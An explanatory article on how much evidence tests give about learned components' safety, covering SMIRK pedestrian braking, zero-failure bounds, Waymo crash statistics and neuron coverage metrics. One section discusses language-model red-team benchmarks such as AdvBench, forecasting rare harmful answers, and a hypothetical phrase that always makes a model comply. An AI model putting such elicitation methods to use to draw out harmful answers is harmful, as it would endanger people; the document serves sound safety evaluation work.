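# Test Volume and Targeted Evidence in the Safety Assurance of Learned Components

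## Learned components and the evidence that they are safe

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car with automatic emergency braking and a language model inside a larger product. When a mistake by the component could hurt someone, its developers and often a regulator want evidence that it is safe before the system goes into use, and much of that evidence comes from tests. How much confidence the tests justify depends on how many there are and how the testers chose them, and specialists disagree about how much each matters. Software engineers were already arguing in the 1990s about whether testers should imitate ordinary use or look for bugs, and much of the theory comes from that time.

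### Why a learned component is hard to assure

Most detectors come from supervised learning. Developers collect pairs of an input and its correct output, such as a camera image and the boxes people have drawn around the pedestrians in it. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a mathematical function until its outputs are close to the correct ones. The aim is for the function to generalise, which means working on images outside the training set too. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change from detailed software specifications to representative data sets.

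The lack of a specification directly affects testing, because a conventional test compares what a program did with a document that states what it should do. A developer can state the purpose of a pedestrian detector in a sentence but cannot turn that sentence into a condition on pixel values. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls the difference between the function people intend and the one they manage to specify a "semantic gap", and points out that the concept of a pedestrian does not exist at the level of pixels. In practice, testers judge correctness against the labels that people attach to the test images, including any errors and judgement calls in those labels.

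A learned component also has no design that a reviewer can read. In a conventional program, an engineer can follow the code and sometimes prove that a dangerous state never occurs. A trained network is a large collection of numbers, and the University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a short guidance page for developers, warns that the lack of explainability makes such models hard to analyse. Engineers can mathematically prove some narrow properties, such as whether a small disturbance of an image can change the output, but Paterson and colleagues report that the techniques do not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use. Safety assurance therefore has to rely more on tests than it would for ordinary software.

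Tests cannot show that a learned component is safe by covering every possible input. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size used in a well-known collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each. That makes 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) concludes from this count that nobody can test them all. A computer that had checked a billion images a second since the beginning of the universe would have checked fewer than 10^27. Images from a car's camera are far larger, so the number of possible images is greater still.

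The figure somewhat overstates the difficulty. Most random greyscale images look like static, as *SINVAD* (2020) notes, and the set of images a camera could plausibly produce is much smaller than the set of all images. That smaller set is still far too large to test exhaustively, and it has no sharp boundary that a tester could use to list its members.

Bridges and engines also face more conditions than anyone can test, yet a modest number of tests still provides substantial evidence about them. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) attributes this to physical behaviour being mostly continuous, so that a few sample points support conclusions about everything between them, whereas a test of software reveals little or nothing about untested cases. Changes too slight for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate image classifier give a wrong answer,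 according to work that *DeepXplore* (2017) reviews. A correct answer on one image therefore does not guarantee correct answers on nearly identical images, even though many neural networks are smooth functions and might be expected to behave more like a bridge.

### A detector that brakes for pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator and is simple enough to serve as an example throughout. When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead and a collision is less than four seconds away, the system passes the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules remove absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at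 full power.

A failure is an output that violates the component's requirements. SMIRK's developers identified two dangerous kinds, and a single count of failures would hide the difference between them. The detector may miss a pedestrian, or it may mistake an object such as a traffic cone for a pedestrian, so that the car brakes for a "ghost". The developers rated missing a pedestrian as more severe and ghost braking as harder to control, since an attentive driver can brake for a person the system missed but can do nothing about a car that brakes by itself.

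The count also depends on what one takes as a single input. SMIRK's detector is allowed to miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7% of images. The camera delivers ten images a second, so missing a pedestrian in one image seldom means missing the person altogether. The developers therefore added a requirement that in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. This second requirement is stricter, because if misses occurred independently in 7% of images, about 4% of runs would contain two or more, which exceeds the 1% allowed. Consecutive images look alike, so real misses probably cluster, which makes the rate per image a poor guide to the danger on the road.

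The operating domain, usually called the operational design domain in driving, is the set of conditions for which designers intend a system. SMIRK's is deliberately narrow. It covers only single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. A scenario describes a course of events that a tester can run within the domain. For example, a child starts five metres from the edge of the road, 60 metres ahead of the car, and crosses from the left at two metres per second. Borg and colleagues varied speed, angle, distance and direction to produce 616 scenarios, and ran each with eight different human figures, for a total of 4,928 runs.

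What this grid lacks is an operational profile, the probability with which each kind of input occurs in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe the operating domain as a profile without its distribution. SMIRK's domain includes children who cross the road; a profile would add how often they do so. With a profile one can define the failure probability, the chance that the component fails on one input drawn from real use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, write it as a sum over all possible inputs:

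θ = Σ Q(x) · φ(x)

Here Q(x) is the probability of input x under the operational profile, and φ(x) is 1 if the component fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of no failures in N independent inputs is then (1 − θ)^N. A component that fails once in 10,000 inputs will process 1,000 inputs without a failure about nine times in ten.

The failure probability therefore depends on both the component and its surroundings. A detector that always misses the child figure but is otherwise perfect would fail in 616 of the 4,928 scenarios, or 12.5%. On a country road where one pedestrian in 200 is a child, and where the profile otherwise matches the grid, its failure probability would be 0.5%. Outside a primary school, it could exceed 50%.

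The inputs with the child form a failure region, a set of inputs on which the component fails for the same reason. Frankl and colleagues define a failure region as the set of failing inputs that some change to the program corrects. They prefer the term to "fault" because two programmers may fix the same failure with different changes, and nothing in the program determines which of them found the real fault. Their caution seems even more justified for a learned component, which has no faulty line of code to point to. Developers usually repair it by adding data and training again, which can alter the output on any input.

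### Two purposes of testing

People test software to find and repair faults, and to judge how reliable the finished product is. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, call the first purpose obvious and the second less so, and remark that testers often infer future reliability from a finite series of results in an arbitrary way.

Each purpose suggests its own way of choosing tests. In operational testing, testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile, so that failures appear at their natural rate. In targeted testing, they choose inputs where they suspect a failure or where a failure would be especially harmful. The older literature contrasts operational testing with "debug testing", a broader category than targeted testing. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) defines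 debug testing to also include tests that satisfy a coverage criterion.

The same set of tests can be good for finding failures but bad for estimating how often they occur in use. Suppose that the detector's only failure region consists of certain images of half-hidden pedestrians, and that one input in 10,000 in real use falls into it. A tester who suspects trouble with half-hidden figures builds scenarios around them, and one in 20 of these hits the region. With 100 such tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is above 99%, compared with about 1% for 100 operational tests. The targeted set is therefore better for a developer who wants to find something to repair. However, its failure rate is not a valid estimate of the failure probability in use, because about 5% of its tests will fail and the true probability is 500 times lower. Targeted tests can also make a component look too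 safe. A tester who suspected the wrong kind of input would see no failures and might think the component safer than it is. Frankl and colleagues show formally that when a test set does not come from the operational profile, its failure rate has no necessary relation to the failure probability in use.

Even when the goal is repair, the best tests are not always those that find the most failures. The same paper constructs a case in which tests aimed at failures are more likely than operational tests to find one, yet the repaired program is less reliable than it would be after operational testing, because the targeted tests mostly find failures in a region that real use rarely reaches.

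Operational testing has its own weakness, which is that testers must know the operational profile. Frankl and colleagues concede that even a crude approximation takes developers considerable effort. SMIRK's developers did not attempt one. They took their pedestrians from the simulator's object catalogue instead of relying on long observation of traffic or accident statistics. This is reasonable for a demonstrator, but it means that no number of runs over the 4,928 scenarios could yield a failure probability for an actual road.

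An assessor also usually knows something relevant before she sees the test results. She may know that the same team has built a similar detector, or that a separate system can stop the car. Prior confidence is the probability she gives to a safety claim before she counts the test results. Zhao and colleagues observe that prior knowledge can sometimes justify sufficient confidence from limited data, provided that the assessor represents it honestly. One way to guard against optimism is conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the least favourable prior that fits what she is willing to assert.

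### Where tests sit in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety engineers often call it a safety case, and the National Research Council calls it a dependability case. The council considers testing indispensable to such a case but very rarely sufficient on its own. In its view, tests that find no failures support a claimed property only to the extent that the developers can justify the link between the tests and that property.

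AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is the most fully worked method of building such a case for learned components. In its six stages, developers define the scope of the safety claim, translate the system's safety requirements into measurable requirements on the model, assemble the data, train the model, verify it, and integrate it into the larger system. Each stage ends with a piece of the argument, and together these make up the assurance case. Even for SMIRK, a system that brakes for one pedestrian in good weather, developers following AMLAS had to produce 34 separate items of evidence and documentation.

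The model is tested at two of these stages, with different data. During training, the developers use internal test data to compare candidate models and choose among them. Because they may improve a model after seeing these results, the results lose some of their value as independent evidence. Verification therefore requires another data set, which has not influenced training and whose collection the development team does not control. In SMIRK, the network trained on figures of three adults, while a child, a construction worker and a woman in business clothes appeared only in the verification data. A detector that had only learned to recognise the three training figures would have had trouble with the new ones. Further tests follow at integration, when the model runs inside the complete system.

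Paterson and colleagues advise that verification data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, and that testers should gather them with an adversarial mindset. In their example, a stop-sign detector, the verification set contains extra images from the extremes of the expected weather and lighting, and images that combine difficulties such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. Where no photographs of such conditions exist, the testers alter ordinary ones. This is largely targeted testing, and the score on such a set is not an estimate of the failure probability. A model that meets its requirement on these cases should do better in use if they really are harder than everyday driving, which needs a separate argument.

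AMLAS structures verification as an argument that the model satisfies a given safety requirement. The supporting claims are that verification was independent of development and that the test results show the requirement is satisfied. Formal proof can be added. The claim about test results depends on three others: the model met the requirement on the test data, the test platform was sufficiently like the real one, and the data were sufficient to check what the requirement was meant to achieve in the operating context. The test scores support only the first of these. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would strengthen that claim but not the other two.

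Paterson and colleagues wrote AMLAS for models that learn from labelled data before deployment, such as image classifiers, and say that generative systems such as large language models are not their main concern. AMLAS also leaves developers to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Four views and three questions

Researchers disagree about what makes tests sufficient evidence that a learned component is safe. Specialists in software reliability tend to hold that only large samples from real use measure risk, since N such tests without a failure show only that the failure probability is below about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Researchers who devise coverage metrics, which measure how much of a network's internal states or operating conditions a test set has exercised, hold that tests suffice when they cover these states or conditions. *DeepXplore* argues that random inputs reach only a small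 part of what a network has learned. Advocates of targeted testing hold that an assessor learns more from a test aimed at a suspected weakness than from another ordinary test. Those who work with assurance cases hold that tests count only in combination with other evidence, such as analysis of the design and the training data.

The views differ on three questions. Which tests reduce risk most, once developers have fixed the faults found? How much does a clean result, or a single failure, prove about the component? Do results from a simulator or test track hold in real use, and do results for the tested version hold for the next release?

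## The case for test volume

An assessor who draws tests at random from real use does not need to predict how the component will fail. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses people under umbrellas, and nobody on the development team has thought of this. A large enough random sample of ordinary traffic will include people under umbrellas. Targeted tests mostly find weaknesses that somebody suspected, and a coverage metric measures only the distinctions its designers built into it.

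The strongest argument for test volume is that only a large random sample can measure how much risk remains. Supporters can make this argument and still accept that targeted tests find more faults per test.

### The zero-failure bound

With p for the failure probability, the chance of no failures in n independent operational tests is (1 − p)^n, as before. An assessor who sees a clean result can ask how large p would have to be before such a result became implausible. If she calls anything below a 5% chance implausible, the limit lies where

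(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so that n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. To support the claim that a component fails less than once in 1,000 inputs, a tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and for less than once in a million, about three million. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure probability, at 95% confidence.

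A 95% confidence level means that a component that fails more often than the bound allows would have less than a 5% chance of producing the clean result. It does not mean that the component has a 95% probability of being safe, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

The formula does not include the number of possible inputs. A random sample of 3,000 images from real use provides as much evidence about a failure probability of one in 1,000 whether there are a million possible images or vastly more. Opinion polls work for the same reason: a sample of 1,000 voters is about as informative in a large country as in a small one. Being unable to test every input is therefore not a reason to reject testing. The number of tests needed depends on how rare failures must be, and for some systems it is enormous.

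### Aircraft software

The best-known reliability requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10^-9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Under the zero-failure bound, supporting a claim to meet this requirement takes three billion hours of testing without a failure.

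In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider an even stricter case, a system that may fail with probability 10^-9 during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

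Developers usually repair each fault as it appears, and statistical models of reliability growth extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

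Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini report that, for one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure reached after 40 failures, and 70 times that reached after 130.

This arithmetic still makes testing feasible for some systems, because the bound depends on the number of inputs rather than hours. A shutdown system that receives one input a month may need to be reliable for only a few inputs over its working life, and a computer can run the corresponding tests quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 days for a system with one input a month and over a million years for one with ten inputs a second. Flight control and a detector that processes ten camera images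 a second both belong to the latter group. Butler and Finelli add that a tester must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

A bound on the failure rate still does not tell an operator how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini derive a simple answer. If a system has run for a time t₀ without a failure, the probability that it runs for a further time t without one is

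t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a system with 1,000 clean hours has even odds of completing another 1,000. It would need 9,000 clean hours to have a 90% chance of completing the next 1,000.

The derivation assumes that failures occur at a constant rate λ, so the chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt). It starts from a flat prior, which treats all values of λ as equally plausible. A failure-free period t₀ then weights each value by e^(−λt₀), which makes high rates less plausible. Averaging the survival chance over these weighted values gives the formula.

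A constant rate means that neither the software nor its surroundings change, and the test period must be representative of later use. The flat prior is harder to defend, and Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic". It puts as much weight on rates between one and two failures an hour as on all rates below one, which is too pessimistic about a system that competent people have built carefully. An assessor with good grounds for prior confidence needs fewer tests, but a short test adds little to that confidence. In one of their examples, an assessor concludes from 1,000 hours without failure that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. She must have already given it a 46% chance before the test.

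### Deaths per mile

Road traffic is a more hopeful case because human drivers set a much lower standard than airliners do. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock start from the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. With that rate as p, the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

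Even this distance would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, and most fleets that deserved to pass would not. Cars exactly as safe as people would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles and would have a 5% chance of causing none. Cars twice as safe would still have only a 22% chance. A realistic test has to allow for some deaths, and then the distances grow:

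| What the test should establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test requires 11 billion miles because chance can hide a small difference in death rates. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and cars that are 20% safer about 99, but counts of that size easily vary by ten in either direction. If the cars were only 5% safer, the test would require 215 billion miles. A tester who accepted an even chance of detecting the 20% improvement could stop at five billion. The standard can also shift during the test. For example, the human death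 rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale, and that is still true. Once the cars are on sale, though, the miles come from customers using them, and one company has now accumulated almost exactly the distance in the table's first cell.

### What Waymo's mileage settles

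Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
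| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain any of these differences. A few hundred million miles are enough to detect them because they are much larger than the 20% improvement in the RAND calculation. Some outcomes needed far fewer miles. Waymo had already reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians at 56.7 million miles, and the figure is 93% after nearly five times that distance. The extra miles help more with rarer kinds of crash, but the results for some of these are still inconclusive. For example, Waymo counts nine head-on collisions with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference that is not statistically significant.

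These are a company's figures about its own product, although it publishes the underlying data. An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The institute found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The difference in police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

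The institute's work also shows how much judgement goes into counting failures. Automated-vehicle companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore examined 736 automated-vehicle crashes from several companies and decided that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have called the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their mileage.

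Waymo states, however, that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it publishes no separate figure for them. Its distance is close to the RAND minimum, but that minimum assumes a record with no deaths and would show only parity with human drivers. The company instead reports a combined category of crashes causing serious injury or death. It claims a 95% reduction in this category, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three crashes against a benchmark of 58. The three may be an undercount, because a crash enters this category only after the company obtains the police report.

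The totals also pool every version of the software that has driven without a human since the service began. Waymo argues that dividing the miles among releases would leave too few for each. The pooled rate fairly describes how the service has affected road safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about the current version. A low average also does not rule out a specific fault, as Waymo's recall over its cars' behaviour around school buses showed.

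### Are deaths the wrong event to count?

One objection to the RAND calculation is that it makes the problem look hard by counting deaths, the rarest event. American drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death. An assessor who counts injuries can therefore establish parity with human drivers after 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which a fleet of 100 cars would cover in two months. If a fatal crash is usually an ordinary crash at a higher speed or with a frailer victim, a car that causes few injuries should also cause few deaths.

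However, the ratio of 70 to one describes human drivers, and a computer may make different mistakes. It does not get tired, so it may avoid most of the minor collisions that come from inattention. But it might, on rare occasions, fail to detect a pedestrian and hit her without braking. Its injury rate would then be very low, but its crashes would be unusually deadly. Waymo acknowledges a version of this problem when it explains why it counts deaths together with serious injuries. A technology that caused deaths but few serious injuries would look much safer than it was if the statistics left out the deaths.

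Waymo's record gives some reason to think its cars do not behave like this. Their advantage over human drivers is larger for serious injuries and deaths than for injuries in general, whereas a car with fewer but deadlier crashes would show the opposite pattern. This supports an inference about deaths, but it cannot replace a count of them because the most severe category contains about three crashes.

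Waymo also cites its simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These targeted tests are useful evidence that the software does not repeat fatal human errors, but they cannot reveal a fatal error that only a computer would make, because human drivers caused all the reconstructed crashes.

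The objection is therefore partly right. Injuries matter in their own right, and counting them takes far fewer miles. But inferring deaths from injuries requires an assumption about how the car fails, and a large random sample was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

### Language models and tests that resemble each other

Public test sets for language models are quite small, even though testing a model takes seconds and requires no driving. The preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight of them, including AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of the 520, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. A service that received a million such prompts a day could give 5,700 harmful answers daily and still be consistent with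 that result.

Whether this is good enough depends on the harm. A model that answered one prompt in 100 harmfully would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But if the model answered one in 1,000 harmfully, it would pass 59% of the time. A tester would need 2,995 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%, and the largest of the eight sets has 2,100. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

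The AdvBench prompts are also a targeted set rather than a random sample of what users type, so a clean result on them does not by itself establish an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers in real use.

Even as a statement about similar prompts, 0.57% is too optimistic, because it treats the 520 prompts as independent. Authors of test sets often write a few templates and vary the wording. If a model refuses one request for bomb-making instructions, it will probably refuse a paraphrase, so the paraphrase adds less information than a new topic would. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For n tests in groups of m, it is

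n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if the whole group always passes or fails together. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%.

Kaur considers this substitution a rule of thumb and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. With the same 52 groups and the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.8%. The substitution overstates the loss here, but the simple bound is too low by either method.

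A tester would learn more from new templates than from more paraphrases of existing ones. At a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives a group the weight of at most ten independent tests, however many prompts it contains. A tester with 52 templates could generate a million variants and have the equivalent of at most 520 independent prompts. The same reasoning applies to consecutive camera images of one pedestrian.

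Sampling several responses to each prompt raises a related problem. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 2 model, which Kaur examines, reports that four of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. At 95% confidence, the rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the published figures do not include how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

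### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Large language-model services answer billions of queries a day, so even a failure that occurs once in a million queries would happen thousands of times daily. To rule out a failure rate that high with the zero-failure bound, a developer would need three million independent queries and a reliable judgement on every answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to reduce the number of queries to a few hundred or a thousand by extracting more information from each.

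A language model's output varies randomly, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. An ordinary test records which of the two occurred. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a query will produce a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Two queries that both drew refusals may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion. A count of failures doesn't capture this difference in how close the model came to failing.

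The forecast concerns the worst queries, those with the highest elicitation probabilities. Among 100,000 queries there will probably be some with higher probabilities than any in a test set of 1,000 from the same source. To estimate how much higher, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They then fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries exceeding it, and extend the line to shares as small as one in 100,000. They expect a line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, and for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the relation is approximately straight.

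The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword rather than of harmful answers in general.

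When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. Underestimating is the worse error in a safety test, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

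The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one such answer is almost certain. A tester who looked only for a query that reliably defeats the model's safeguards would miss this risk.

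All of this assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that real attackers adapt to the model, while their simulated ones did not. Operational testing makes the same assumption, so this weakness is not unique to the forecast, but more recent work suggests that the assumption matters a great deal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and finds that the estimates vary substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as with the model.

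Unlike the zero-failure bound, the forecast also depends on the worst queries in the test set resembling the still worse ones outside it. Suppose that one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply. A random test set of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of not containing the phrase. The ten highest scores would then all come from other queries, and the fitted line would not reflect the danger, although the phrase would appear about twice in 100,000 queries. The zero-failure bound would still be correct, because it only puts such queries at less than 0.3% of the total.

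The experiments by Jones and colleagues do not rule out a sudden jump of this kind. One model with one set of instructions wrote all the queries about a given substance, which makes a smooth progression from bad queries to worse ones more likely than it would be among millions of unrelated users. They also expect the line to extend to billions of queries, which is at least a million times a test set of 1,000, but the largest deployment they simulated was at most 1,000 times the size of the test set.

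Better estimates for individual queries would help with only part of this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure elicitation probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a chosen query with 500 samples, where the zero-failure bound would require 30,000. The technique, known as importance sampling, alters the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more readily, then corrects for how much less likely the original model was to give each one. It does not show which queries users will send, or whether the test set is missing a rare and dangerous one.

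Jones and colleagues also propose applying their method to live traffic, updating the forecast as real queries arrive. The sample then comes from actual use and grows to the size the bound requires, as Waymo's mileage did, but any failure in it will already have reached a user.

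## The case for coverage metrics

A random sample can show how often a component fails, but not what the sample left out. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses people in wheelchairs, and none of 3,000 random images contains a wheelchair. The test records no failures and the zero-failure bound holds, but nobody learns of the gap. Researchers who favour coverage metrics want a score that exposes such gaps before release.

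Programmers have measured code coverage in ordinary software for decades. A tool records which lines of the program run during the tests and lists the rest. If a braking program has separate instructions for speeds above 60 km/h and every test ran at 40 km/h, those instructions appear on the list and the tester adds a faster test. A fault in a line that never ran could not have caused a failure, so passing the tests is no evidence about that line, and programmers treat low coverage as a warning. They do not treat high coverage as a guarantee, because a line that ran once without trouble may still go wrong with other values.

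Code coverage is nearly useless for a trained network. The program that runs the network repeats the same arithmetic for every image, so processing a single photograph executes almost all of it. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, and no line of code corresponds to "pedestrian" or "wheelchair". In 2017 *DeepXplore* proposed counting the neurons that tests activate instead of the lines of code they execute.

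### Neurons instead of lines

A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results together with a constant. In many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. In the first layer the inputs x are pixel values, and in later layers they are the activations of the previous layer. The last layer turns the activations it receives into an answer such as "pedestrian".

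An image activates a neuron if a exceeds a threshold t, which is usually zero or slightly more. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test image activates:

NC = (neurons with a > t for at least one test image) / (all neurons)

The metric is based on the idea that each neuron has learned its own feature, so an inactive neuron marks a feature that the tests have not exercised. *DeepXplore* also used the score to create new tests. It altered images to activate more neurons and looked for cases where several networks trained for the same task disagreed, which avoided labelling every image by hand.

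### Full coverage from two images

A hypothetical detector bases its final decision on four neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to parts of a human figure, and neurons 3 and 4 to parts of a vehicle. The detector adds the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracts those of neurons 3 and 4, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Total | Output |
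|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on an empty road | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | Pedestrian (correct) |
| Parked car | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1.4 | No pedestrian (correct) |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | No pedestrian (wrong) |

The pedestrian and the parked car together activate all four neurons, so neuron coverage reaches 100% after two correct answers. The detector still misses the person pushing a bicycle, because that image activates the "human" and "vehicle" neurons at once, which no earlier test did. A tester who stopped at full coverage would never have tried that image, and adding it would not change the score.

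Two images would not be enough for a real network, which may have tens of thousands of neurons. But Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, cite earlier experiments in which only a few inputs achieved 100% neuron coverage.

The comparison with code also has a more basic flaw. A skipped line of code has no effect on the output, but every neuron takes part in the calculation for every image, and an activation of zero is information too. The detector classified the parked car correctly partly because neurons 1 and 2 stayed at zero. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, also object that a neuron counted as inactive can still affect the prediction. A low score therefore does not identify an untested part of the network the way an unexecuted line identifies an untested part of a program.

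### Finer divisions of a neuron's range

The two-image problem arises partly because neuron coverage recognises only two states, active and inactive. DeepGauge, a set of metrics that followed a year later, uses the training data to find the lowest and highest activation of each neuron and divides that range into k equal sections. With N neurons, k-multisection coverage is

KMNC = (sections that at least one test image reaches) / (k × N)

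Suppose each of the four neurons in the example ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and k is 5. The images of the pedestrian and the parked car then reach only 8 of the 20 sections, or 40%. The image of the person pushing a bicycle reaches four more, which raises the score to 60%, although it did not raise neuron coverage.

The metric still treats each neuron separately. Five images could reach all 20 sections if each image put every neuron in a new section. But the four neurons can occupy 5⁴ = 625 combinations of sections, and those five images would have tried only five of them.

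Another DeepGauge metric, boundary coverage, counts activations outside the range seen in training, where the network has had no practice. If U is the number of neurons that some test pushes above their training maximum, and L the number that some test pushes below their minimum, then

NBC = (U + L) / (2 × N)

A variant called strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper side, U / N. Tests usually cannot reach the lower side for neurons whose activation cannot fall below zero, so boundary coverage may not rise much above 50%.

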